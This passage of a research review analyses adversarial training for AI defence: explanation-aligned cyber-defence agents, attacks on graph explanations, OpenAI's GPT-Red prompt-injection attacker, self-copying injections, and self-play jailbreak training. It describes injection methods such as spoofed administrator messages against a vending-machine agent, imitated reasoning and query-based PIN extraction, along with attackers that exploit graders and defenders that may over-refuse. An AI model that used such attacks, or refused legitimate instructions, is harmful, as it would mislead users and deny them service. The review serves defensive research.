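That difference of about 0.01 is small next to the 0.08 charge for disconnecting a machine while the intruder is gaining administrator rights. During normal operation, however, the charge is zero. A response with a tidier explanation could then beat a less disruptive one, even if it disconnects a healthy machine. (This is an inference from the formulas. The exact sizes also depend on how the researchers rescaled the rewards, which DeepStage keeps between −1 and 1.)

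Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that adding a term to a reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the term is the difference in some score between one state and the next. DeepXplain's explanation terms do not have this form, so they can change which policy is best.

### Results against scripted attacks

The test network had six virtual machines, and a seventh acted as the attacker. Caldera, a tool for reproducing known attack methods, ran ten basic attack scripts and random variations of them while ordinary activity continued in the background. Phan and Bauschert averaged their results over ten runs.

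A defence succeeded if it kept the intruder from reaching critical stages such as receiving commands from outside the network or stealing data. The F1 score is the average over the six attack stages. The risk-aware baseline is an earlier reinforcement-learning defender that relies on a precomputed map of possible attack paths.

| Defender | Average F1 | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware baseline | 0.728 | 68.5% |
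| DeepStage without stage weights | 0.797 | 76.7% |
| DeepStage | 0.887 | 84.7% |
| DeepXplain without the alignment loss | 0.900 | not given |
| DeepXplain without the confidence term | 0.910 | not given |
| DeepXplain | 0.915 | 89.6% |

DeepXplain cut the share of attacks that got through by about a third, from 15.3% to 10.4%. Most of the F1 gain seems to come from the alignment loss, because removing the confidence term lowered F1 by only 0.005, but the paper does not report how much results varied between runs, so a difference that small could be due to chance. The DeepStage figures match those in the earlier paper exactly at every stage. If Phan and Bauschert reused them, some of the gain could come from differences between the two sets of runs.

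The experiment also doesn't show that the content of the explanations mattered, because any extra term that limits how a policy uses its inputs might improve the policy slightly. Training an agent with its evidence shuffled between unrelated situations would test this. If that agent did as well as DeepXplain, the improvement would not be due to the content of the explanations.

The scripted attacks did not take the defence into account or adjust to it, and neither paper mentions reserving any of the ten scripts for testing. The success rate also excludes harm to users, so an agent that disconnected every machine at the first alert would score well by stopping nearly every attack. DeepStage's evaluation included the disruption caused by its responses, but DeepXplain's results do not.

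### What the confidence score misses

DeepXplain's explanations had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.71 when the researchers added the same explanation tools to DeepStage after training. The problems below are inferences from the formulas, and the experiments did not test for them.

The graph term, $C_{\text{graph}}$, always lies between 0.9 and 1 because the system keeps nodes until they hold at least 90% of the importance. It therefore adds at least 0.36 to the confidence score, however poor the explanation is. If both systems used the 90% rule, the graph term can account for at most 0.04 of the 0.15 difference between them. The rest must come from the time and consistency terms, which DeepXplain's training raises directly. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the training raised the terms it was designed to raise.

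The time term favours sudden events. It is 0 when all ten windows matter equally, and 0.70 when only two matter, both equally. A slow intruder may leave a small trace in every window, and an accurate explanation of that intrusion would then score badly.

The policy and the evidence both depend on the same graph summary and stage estimate, so agreement between them is not an independent check. If the system mistakes a routine backup for an intruder spreading between machines, GNNExplainer will find the nodes that led to that mistake, and the mistaken stage probabilities will enter the evidence directly. The alignment loss then rewards the policy for relying on the same error.

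A false explanation can therefore score higher than an accurate one. Suppose an intruder causes a burst of suspicious but harmless activity on a server, and both the stage estimate and the chosen response depend on it. If all the importance falls in one window and the two attributions agree exactly, the confidence is at least 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.96. The explanation in the worked example scored 0.83, though it could be entirely correct.

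Phan and Bauschert also measured fidelity, or how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when they remove the parts the explanation marks as important. DeepXplain scored 0.79, and DeepStage with added explanations scored 0.62. Cheng and colleagues describe a companion test that removes the unimportant parts and checks that little changes. Both tests help check whether the model relies on the highlighted events, but they can't show whether those events were part of the attack, since a model can rely heavily on a decoy.

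Training on explanations can also make them less informative. For example, if developers penalise a language model for describing shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

### An intruder who writes part of the evidence

Every process an intruder starts and every file they open adds to the provenance graph, so they can shape the graph without tampering with the logs.

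Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, measured how much this can harm detection. They simulated intruders who added links between malicious and harmless nodes, and tested three published detectors that read provenance graphs. The detectors' F1 scores were 0.95 to 0.97 without manipulation, 0.81 to 0.85 when it affected 10% of the graph, and 0.49 to 0.66 when it affected 50%. Sang and colleagues note that manipulation at the 50% level would be hard to carry out without leaving traces.

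Their own detector, MirGuard, learns to give similar descriptions to a graph and to altered copies of it. The alterations follow rules about what can happen on a real computer. For example, they never link a file directly to a network connection. MirGuard's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.94 at 10% and 0.89 at 50%. DeepXplain might benefit from similar training, but it would also need explanations that withstand manipulation.

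Graph explanations, like attribution maps for images, can change drastically even when the prediction stays the same. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked several explanation methods, including GNNExplainer. The attacker could add or remove two edges, but could not remove any that the original explanation had marked as important. The model also still had to give the correct answer. The attacker knew the formula that the explanation method minimises and the edges it had selected, but not the model's internal parameters.

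The table shows how many of GNNExplainer's originally selected edges were missing from the new explanation.

| Graphs | Two random changes | Two chosen changes | Chosen without knowing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Online discussions (Reddit) | 33% | 48% | 46% |

Random changes alone replaced about a third of the selected edges, so GNNExplainer, like LIME, is unstable even without an attacker.

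Li and colleagues describe a case that resembles network defence. A model correctly identifies a malicious account on a social network, but the account's owner has added links to ordinary users. The model's explanation points to those links, so a moderator may suspect the ordinary users too. In a company network, an explanation altered this way could direct an analyst to an innocent employee's computer.

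These results do not give a failure rate for DeepXplain, because the researchers did not test provenance graphs. Those graphs can be much larger than a molecule, so changing two edges might matter less. An intruder also usually can't delete events from a well-protected log, which leaves only adding edges. But ordinary activity on a computer can add thousands of edges, so an intruder could add more than two.

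In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the explanation method. They designed their attack for PGExplainer, but it also altered GNNExplainer's explanations. As with the joint attacks on image classifiers, a correct-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that nobody has interfered.

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that two earlier defences were ineffective against the 2024 attack and introduced XGNNCert, which offers guaranteed but limited protection. XGNNCert splits a graph's edges into many groups, adds possible edges that the graph does not contain, and takes a majority vote over the resulting explanations. Each altered edge can affect only one vote, so a few changes cannot overturn a clear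 majority.

On one artificial dataset, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five truly important edges would remain in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. An attacker might still displace the other three. The method also considers every possible pair of nodes, about 50 million in a graph with 10,000 nodes, so it would need substantial changes to work on a busy network.

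### When false evidence affects the agent

How much a manipulated explanation can harm DeepXplain depends on whether the agent is still learning. The policy chooses its response from the belief before the explanation is produced, so once training has ended, a false explanation can mislead the analyst but cannot change that response. To change it, an intruder would have to mislead the stage estimate or the policy itself, a residual weakness that DeepStage shares.

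If the agent keeps learning in a live network, the alignment loss can pull the policy towards whatever evidence the intruder has planted. Training with explanations would introduce this weakness, because an agent trained without them has no alignment loss. An intruder could also manipulate the basic reward. In the experiments, the researchers knew the true stage of each attack because they had scripted it. A live system would have to estimate the stage, so an intruder who appeared to retreat could cause the agent to receive the full reward for an ineffective response.

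Researchers could train two copies of the agent on the same manipulated events, one with the explanation terms and one without, and compare how they respond to later attacks.

### Provoking the defender into disrupting users

An intruder may also want the agent to respond. If the agent disconnects a payroll server because suspicious activity seems to involve it, employees lose the service even though the intruder never broke in. The agent's ability to respond creates this weakness, since a system that only raised an alert would have left the server running. Kott (2023) describes the general trade-off in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*: a defender's action can harm a friendly computer, but doing nothing can also lead to losses.

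In a related study, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) attacked two strong defenders on a simulated company network of 13 machines. The defenders were CardiffUni, which had won a competition on this network, and KEEP. Both completely stopped the two fixed attackers from the competition.

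The researchers then trained new attackers and gave some of them two new abilities, flooding machines with traffic and breaking in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. Attackers that could flood received a reward for flooding at least three machines before moving on, to distract the defender. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the network's critical server.

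| Attacker's new abilities | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| Quiet break-ins | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

An attacker cannot advance on a machine while flooding it, so flooding can help only indirectly. Distraction is a plausible explanation for KEEP's drop from perfect protection to 43%, but Potteiger and colleagues do not report which responses the floods triggered. CardiffUni lost badly even to an attacker with no new abilities, so its perfect record against the fixed attackers was weak evidence of its strength.

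Retraining KEEP against the new attackers worked well, but it then did modestly worse against one of the original attackers. Its score against that attacker fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9, depending on the abilities it had trained against. The score combines penalties for compromised machines with a penalty for restoring a machine, which interrupts its users, so it is unclear from the score whether the retrained defender let more intrusions through or disrupted more users. The retrained defender might also lose to a newly trained attacker, as in the Go experiments, but this study did not test that.

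Adding a penalty for disruption may not be enough to prevent it. Bates and colleagues used different rewards to train defenders on a faster version of the same network. The standard reward combines many penalties, including one for restoring machines. A much simpler reward gave the agent 1 point for each step in which no machine was compromised and the intruder remained in the part of the network used by ordinary employees. The agent trained with the simpler reward restored machines less often, even though it wasn't penalised for restoring them.

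With the simpler reward, the attacker also gained administrator rights on the company's main servers less often, 1.3 times per episode instead of 21.8. But the attacker disrupted the critical server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the average number of compromised machines was also higher, at 3.1 instead of 2.0. Bates and colleagues add that simple rewards work well here partly because each episode starts with an almost clean network.

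These results make it hard to predict how much disruption DeepXplain's more complicated reward would cause, so researchers would have to measure it. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes a newer simulation, CAGE Challenge 4, that makes this easier. In it, simulated employees use the network alongside the attackers, and the defenders have to keep routine operations going. Researchers could add an intruder that earns a reward for each minute of service employees lose, then compare the losses with the agent's responses switched on and off.

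Requiring an analyst to approve the most disruptive responses would limit the damage. DeepStage's list assigns a cost of 0.8 or more to only three responses: disconnecting a machine, restoring from a backup and returning to an earlier snapshot. However, an intruder may spread while the system waits for approval. The analyst would also need more than DeepXplain's explanation and confidence score, because the intruder may have caused the events that both depend on. Showing which of those events came from accounts or machines already under suspicion would help the analyst spot a provoked response.

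## OpenAI's GPT-Red: an attacker and defenders trained together

Potteiger and colleagues retrained their network defender only after new attackers had beaten it, whereas OpenAI trains an attacker and its defenders at the same time. The attacker, GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a language model that writes prompt injections. It trains against other language models that learn to resist them. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6, one of its public models.

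OpenAI had used automated attackers before GPT-Red, and it retrained the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas web browser after one of them uncovered a new class of prompt injection. GPT-Red is a much larger effort. According to the paper *GPT-Red*, its training took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, and more than any other published safety training run.

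The training covers indirect injections, where the attack is in an email, web page or file that the model reads, and direct injections, where an attacker uses a chat message to try to override higher-priority rules, such as the developer's. A smaller part of the training covers jailbreaks.

### What the attacker may change

In the earlier example of an assistant asked for a summary of the day's email, GPT-Red might control the body of one message, but not the user's request or the email program. In general, it is allowed to edit one tool response (the text a model gets back from a search engine, email program or other software) or a few unimportant files. It is never allowed to edit privileged files, such as one containing a user's standing instructions for an agent.

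In some tasks the attack has to be a picture, such as a banner advertisement or a scanned receipt. If the picture replaces a real document, it must keep the facts that the defender needs for the user's task.

GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. It can also make a limited number of test runs. For each run, it saves a draft attack in a file, and a tool inserts the draft in the chosen place, runs the defender and returns the result, often with the probabilities that the defender assigned to its own words. Few real attackers get such good feedback. For example, someone who emails an attack to a company's assistant may never see what the assistant did with the message.

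When a defender was guarding a secret PIN, GPT-Red learned to find it with a series of these queries, each of which narrowed the range of possible values. If each query can distinguish between ten groups of values, four queries are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

OpenAI measured how much feedback helps an attacker, using a frozen attacker with no special training for the task. One version made independent attempts, and the other saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. A test case counted as a success if at least one attempt worked. For the same number of queries, the version with feedback succeeded in more cases, and its advantage grew with more queries.

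An attacker in training will also break the rules if doing so increases its reward. For instance, it could rewrite parts of a search tool that no outsider can reach. OpenAI therefore inserts each attack in a fixed position and uses programs and language models to reject, without reward, any attack that breaks the rules, which may include a length limit or the format of a genuine tool response.

### Two rewards and a seven-step loop

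GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack is valid and achieves its goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outsider, running untrusted code or deleting a directory. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

The two rewards are not always opposites. If the defender ignores the injection but writes a useless summary, both sides have failed.

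Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Pick a task, a starting set of files and one of the defenders.
2. Choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve, and give the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit a final attack. The test runs do not count.
4. Check that the attack is valid. If it is not, the attacker's reward is 0.
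5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Calculate the rewards.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training in areas such as web browsing, email and programming. OpenAI turns a task into an attack scenario by giving the attacker access to one spot in it, so it can produce many scenarios without designing each one.

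Jailbreaks have no user task to protect, so they need a different reward. A language model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

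### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse and kept producing a narrow class of attacks. An invented example shows why. Suppose two styles of attack have these success rates:

| | Against defender 1 | Against defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Style A | 60% | 10% |
| Style B | 40% | 50% |

An attacker that meets only defender 1 does best with style A, so training pushes it to use that style every time. If it meets both defenders equally often, style A succeeds 35% of the time on average and style B 45%. An attacker that first tests which defender it faces and then picks the better style succeeds 55% of the time. Against a varied population of defenders, an attacker therefore does better by keeping several styles and learning when to use each.

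OpenAI looked for this behaviour by training an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then testing the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests the attacker had fitted its attacks to particular opponents. The other evidence that the attacks varied is thin, since it rests mainly on the researchers' own reading of them rather than on a count of distinct strategies.

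### Frozen attackers and learning attackers

Self-play takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI tested whether an attacker that needs less could work as well. It trained a smaller GPT-5 model to resist direct injections from three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and a model that learned by self-play. On attacks held out from training, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. A likely reason is that a defender soon learns to resist the attacks a frozen model tends to write, and then learns nothing from most of the attacks that follow.

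During self-play, the attack success rate rose and fell as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. This looks like the chase between attacks A and B near the start of the report, in which neither side made lasting progress.

Saved copies of the models from different stages of training suggest that both the attacker and the defender improved. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, old or new. They would not have had this general advantage if the two models had only been cycling through the same strategies. The defender's score on held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily. By contrast, attackers trained against a fixed defender mainly learned to beat that defender, and they were more prone to mode collapse.

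Since the later attackers also beat the earlier defenders, they were probably exploiting residual weaknesses, as the later Go attackers did. Similarly, when OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. These totals don't rule out a few attacks that work only on the newer model, and OpenAI does not report a paired comparison.

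### People and GPT-Red on the same scenarios

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-Red*, that its attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

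GPT-Red's training accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better once it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still.

The result also seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues, who found that human testers succeeded in every case on a set where automated search succeeded in 69%. The two teams may have counted successes differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a case as a success if any tester succeeded, whereas OpenAI describes its measure as an average. Averaging over many people's attempts gives a much lower figure. OpenAI also cautions that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

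In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a programming agent in ten new scenarios. They could attempt the scenarios in any order and apply what they learned in one to the next. Over three runs each, they did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

The third test used a real vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office and that an AI agent ran. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent, a simulated copy to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

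It achieved all three against the live agent, using false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. A test on one vending machine can't establish a general success rate, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent. Without any retraining, ordinary software could check who sent a message before letting the agent change a price, and this check would work even if the agent believed the false details.

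### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. It then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6, which took no part in the self-play. The defence therefore adapts between releases. OpenAI had already trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors.

To make the test harder than the training, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against an existing model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held out one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and left out programming agents altogether.

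| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, held-out task collections and programming agents | GPT-Red | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| Competition scenarios, attacked afresh | GPT-Red, with queries | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
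| Imitated reasoning | An attacker that specialised in it | Resisted 95.9% |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

The attacks in the fourth row exploit the reasoning that current language models write out before they act. An injection can imitate the style of that reasoning, and the model may then treat the attacker's conclusion as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, so the improvement is large.

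Part of this result is less impressive than it looks, because the test attacks come from a training run that had specialised in this trick, so older models were bound to do badly against them. OpenAI also notes that some of its direct-injection tests resemble the training data. The 95.9% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist a known class of attack, but little evidence that it would resist a new one.

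The first row is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, and its results are much less reassuring. In the worst of those tests, nearly half the attacks still worked. That isn't an estimate of everyday risk, because many of the attacks were included because they were strong. Some of the failures may also be grading errors, since OpenAI says that ambiguous tasks and unreliable grading sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%.

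### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

GPT-Red generated the training attacks and most of the test attacks. Any kind of attack it never generates is missing from both, and the scores will not show the gap. The split by strength doesn't solve this, because weak and strong attacks can use the same strategy.

The held-out programming tasks tested GPT-5.6 in a new setting, but with the same attacker. The human attacks came from a different source, but they are a fixed list from a competition in late 2025, so nobody designed them to beat GPT-5.6. The Go programs also resisted old attacks more easily than new ones.

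OpenAI's results don't include a test of GPT-5.6 against an attacker newly trained to beat it, which is the kind of test the repaired Go programs often failed. GPT-Red can adjust its attack to GPT-5.6 through queries, so OpenAI's repeated exercise is much tougher than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker that had also trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more than 4% of the time, perhaps much more. Some of GPT-5.6's advantage over GPT-5.5 could also come from GPT-Red's lack of practice against the newer model. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models, and testing one of them on a frozen GPT-5.6 would show how often such an attacker succeeds.

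The low percentages are also success rates per attempt, not per target. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. Even at 0.05%, a thousand attempts would give a 39% chance. These figures are rough, because the successes probably cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. But OpenAI ran the exercise without the additional safeguards in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

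Indirect injections remain the harder problem. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the later model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 97.13% figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's own safety document. The tests differ from those for GPT-5.6, so it is unclear from these numbers whether resistance improved between the two models.

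Cross adds that a model's score covers only part of the system. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its software for connecting language models to tools. An injection could exploit how the software turned the model's output into actions and run unauthorised code. Adversarial training of the model would not have fixed these flaws.

### What the resistance might cost

OpenAI says in its announcement that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities did not decline and that it tested the model for over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests), but it gives no figures. The paper lists over-refusal as one of its measures but gives no figures either, so outsiders have to take the result on trust.

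The reward makes blanket refusal unlikely, but a model could still become overcautious by learning to ignore legitimate instructions. People often want an agent to follow instructions in a file, such as the steps for installing a program. One of the published attacks imitates an error message with an instruction to change a project's settings, and programming tools routinely produce genuine messages like this. A model that had learned to ignore all of them would resist more injections but be worse at its job. A good test would put a legitimate instruction in the same place as each injection, then count how often the model follows the injections and how often it ignores the legitimate instructions.

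### When the attacker exploits the grader

In the direct-injection tasks, the defender has a set of rules, and a program often checks whether its answer broke one. The attackers learned to look for rules that the program applies too strictly. In one task, the rules banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the program would count as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

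Another attack asked for a data structure nested so deeply that the model was likely to misplace a bracket and break a rule about valid formatting. The model would then have failed through lack of skill, not because it had been manipulated into disobeying anyone.

Such attacks could train the defender to misapply developers' rules, though this is an inference and OpenAI reports no such harm. For example, a developer who bans symbols almost certainly means emoji. If the defender loses reward whenever it answers in Chinese under that ban, it may learn to answer in English or decline. The adversarial training would then have introduced a weakness by making the service worse for Chinese-speaking users.

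The test scores would not reveal whether a model had adopted the grader's mistaken reading. One of OpenAI's test sets for GPT-5.6 consists of attacks that exploit ambiguity in the task or the grader, so such a model would score well on it. Researchers could look for the problem by having people judge the model's answers to harmless requests in many languages, under the same rules, before and after the training.

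### Injections that copy themselves

In June 2026 OpenAI found injections that make an agent carry out the attacker's task and then copy the injection into its own output, where another agent might read it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the company published the finding on 25 September. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI had trained GPT-Red-style attackers to produce this behaviour by also requiring each injection to make the defender repeat it on a channel that others can see.

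In the simplest case, the agent answered an email and included the injection in its reply. In another, it deleted a folder of reports and then copied the injection into a file. In both cases, the attacker and the victim were research models based on the small GPT-5.4-mini. A longer attack, which led GPT-5.5 through a series of Slack messages, came from another copy of GPT-5.5.

All of this happened in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effects outside it. Each example also involves one agent that reproduces the injection, not a chain of agents that infect one another. Whether a chain would keep going depends on two numbers. If each affected agent passes the injection to $m$ other agents, and a share $p$ of those fall for it, the number of affected agents grows at first when

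$$m \times p > 1$$

If $p$ is 3%, an agent would have to reach more than 33 others for the injection to keep spreading. An agent might reach that many by posting in a company-wide channel, though not by answering a single email. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring for a self-copying injection than for an ordinary one.

OpenAI is responding by making self-copying one of the attacker's goals when it trains future models, which should lower $p$. Companies can also lower $m$. Cross suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent sends bulk messages, which would slow the spread even if the model were fooled.

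### The attacker as a security risk

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that it does not release the attacker's skills to the public along with the defences. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to let anyone else use.

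A thief who obtained GPT-Red could also use it on other companies' systems, since the imitated-reasoning attack worked on a wide range of models. The stored attacks would be useful even without GPT-Red, especially those that still work against GPT-5.6. These attacks would mostly exploit weaknesses that the models already had, so the defence has not made the models easier to fool. But without the defence, nobody would have built such an effective tool for finding those weaknesses.

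Secrecy also prevents other researchers from repeating OpenAI's tests or trying GPT-Red on their own models. It may protect the public only for a while, because researchers outside OpenAI discovered the imitated-reasoning attack independently, and GPT-5.5's results show that general-purpose models are already fairly good attackers without special training.

### Self-RedTeam, a smaller and open experiment

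In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried self-play on five freely available Llama and Qwen models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025, and its code is public. The method deals with jailbreaks, not injections hidden in tool responses.

A single model plays both attacker and defender. It starts with either a harmful request or a harmless one that looks similar. As the attacker, it rewrites the request to disguise a harmful one or make a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it answers without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

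The table shows what the defender earns if each part of the reward is worth 1 point. The attacker earns the opposite.

| Request | Defender's answer | For harmlessness | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
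| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If half the requests are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that judges every case correctly averages 2. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping the original intent of the request, which stops it from turning every harmless request into a harmful one. One drawback of the design, shown in the second row, is that answering a harmful request carefully and steering the person to safe information scores lower than a flat refusal.

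Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. Let $r(a,d)$ be the score that a reward model gives when the attacker sends prompt $a$ and the defender follows policy $d$, with safe answers scoring at least 0. They assume that a plain refusal scores exactly 0. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where the defender's policy is $d^*$ and the average score is $v$. Then for every prompt $a$,

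$$r(a,d^*) \;\ge\; \min_{a'} r(a',d^*) \;=\; v \;\ge\; 0$$

The equality holds because the attacker would switch to any prompt that gave a lower score. The last step holds because a defender with a negative average could do better by refusing everything. So no prompt can score below 0, which means every answer is safe.

The proof is correct, but its conditions are hard to meet. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that learners in games of this kind can cycle without settling, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice. The proof also defines "safe" by the reward model's score, so the guarantee does not cover an unsafe answer that the reward model scores as safe.

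Self-RedTeam's main result agrees with OpenAI's. An attacker trained against a fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, while self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied, as measured by similarity in meaning. Across 14 benchmarks, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success rates on models that already had ordinary safety training, by 95% in the best case.

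Liu and colleagues are more open about their method's drawback. Training on the game's rewards alone produced models that seldom refused harmless requests, but it could make them worse at open-ended conversation. They therefore offer an optional second kind of training, on examples the model itself generated, to preserve its general abilities.

Using one model for both roles saves computing, but the finished defender has also been trained as an attacker. Anyone who downloads it could probably recover the attack skills by giving it the attacker's instructions. The danger is probably small with a 14-billion-parameter model, but if a model as capable as GPT-Red were trained this way, the product itself would have the attacker's skills.

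## When more training attacks produced a weaker defence

OpenAI used a great deal of computing to make GPT-Red a more successful attacker, but more successful attackers do not always supply better training data. In November 2026, He and colleagues trained agents on attacks from two smaller attackers. The agent trained on attacks from the attacker that broke more tasks was easier to hijack. They blame mode collapse, in which an attacker keeps reusing a few strategies. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding.

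### Two attackers against one small model

The two attackers were PISmith, from the paper *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), and RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections.

He and colleagues ran each attacker for 250 training steps against Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The attackers worked on 560 tasks, each pairing a user's request with a goal for the attacker. The group then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on all the successful attacks from each attacker.

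They then tested the copies on 40 cases from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections that imitate the formatting of chat messages. TAP and GENETIC are iterative attackers that can make about 250 attempts per case, and they succeed on a case if any attempt works. The last row of the table gives the highest of the three success rates.

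| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks broken at least once | 187 of 560 (33.39%) | 385 of 560 (68.75%) |
| Working attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Worst attack success rate after training | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

The group took ten cases from each of AgentDojo's four areas, choosing only those in which a fixed attack had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe performance on 40 cases where the undefended model was known to be vulnerable, rather than on typical cases.

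The sample is also small, at 40 cases. If the two results came from independent samples, the 20-point gap would have a standard error of about 11 points, so chance would be hard to rule out. Testing both agents on the same cases makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but differences between training runs add uncertainty.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with supervised training, in which the agent learns to copy the actions the undefended model took on clean data. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the worst attack broke.

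| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups, but only the first gap is large. On Llama-8B, the two attackers collected almost the same number of attacks (1,671 and 1,783), so those two rows are a poor test of whether a bigger collection matters. The results are good evidence that collecting many more attacks does not always improve a defence, but weaker evidence that it can make a defence worse.

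### How one success crowds out other strategies

Both attackers learn from groups of attempts at the same task, using the kind of update described near the start of the report. An attempt with reward $r$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) has the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The first row of the table is the earlier example, and the other rows show how the advantages change as successes become more common.

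| Successes in four attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
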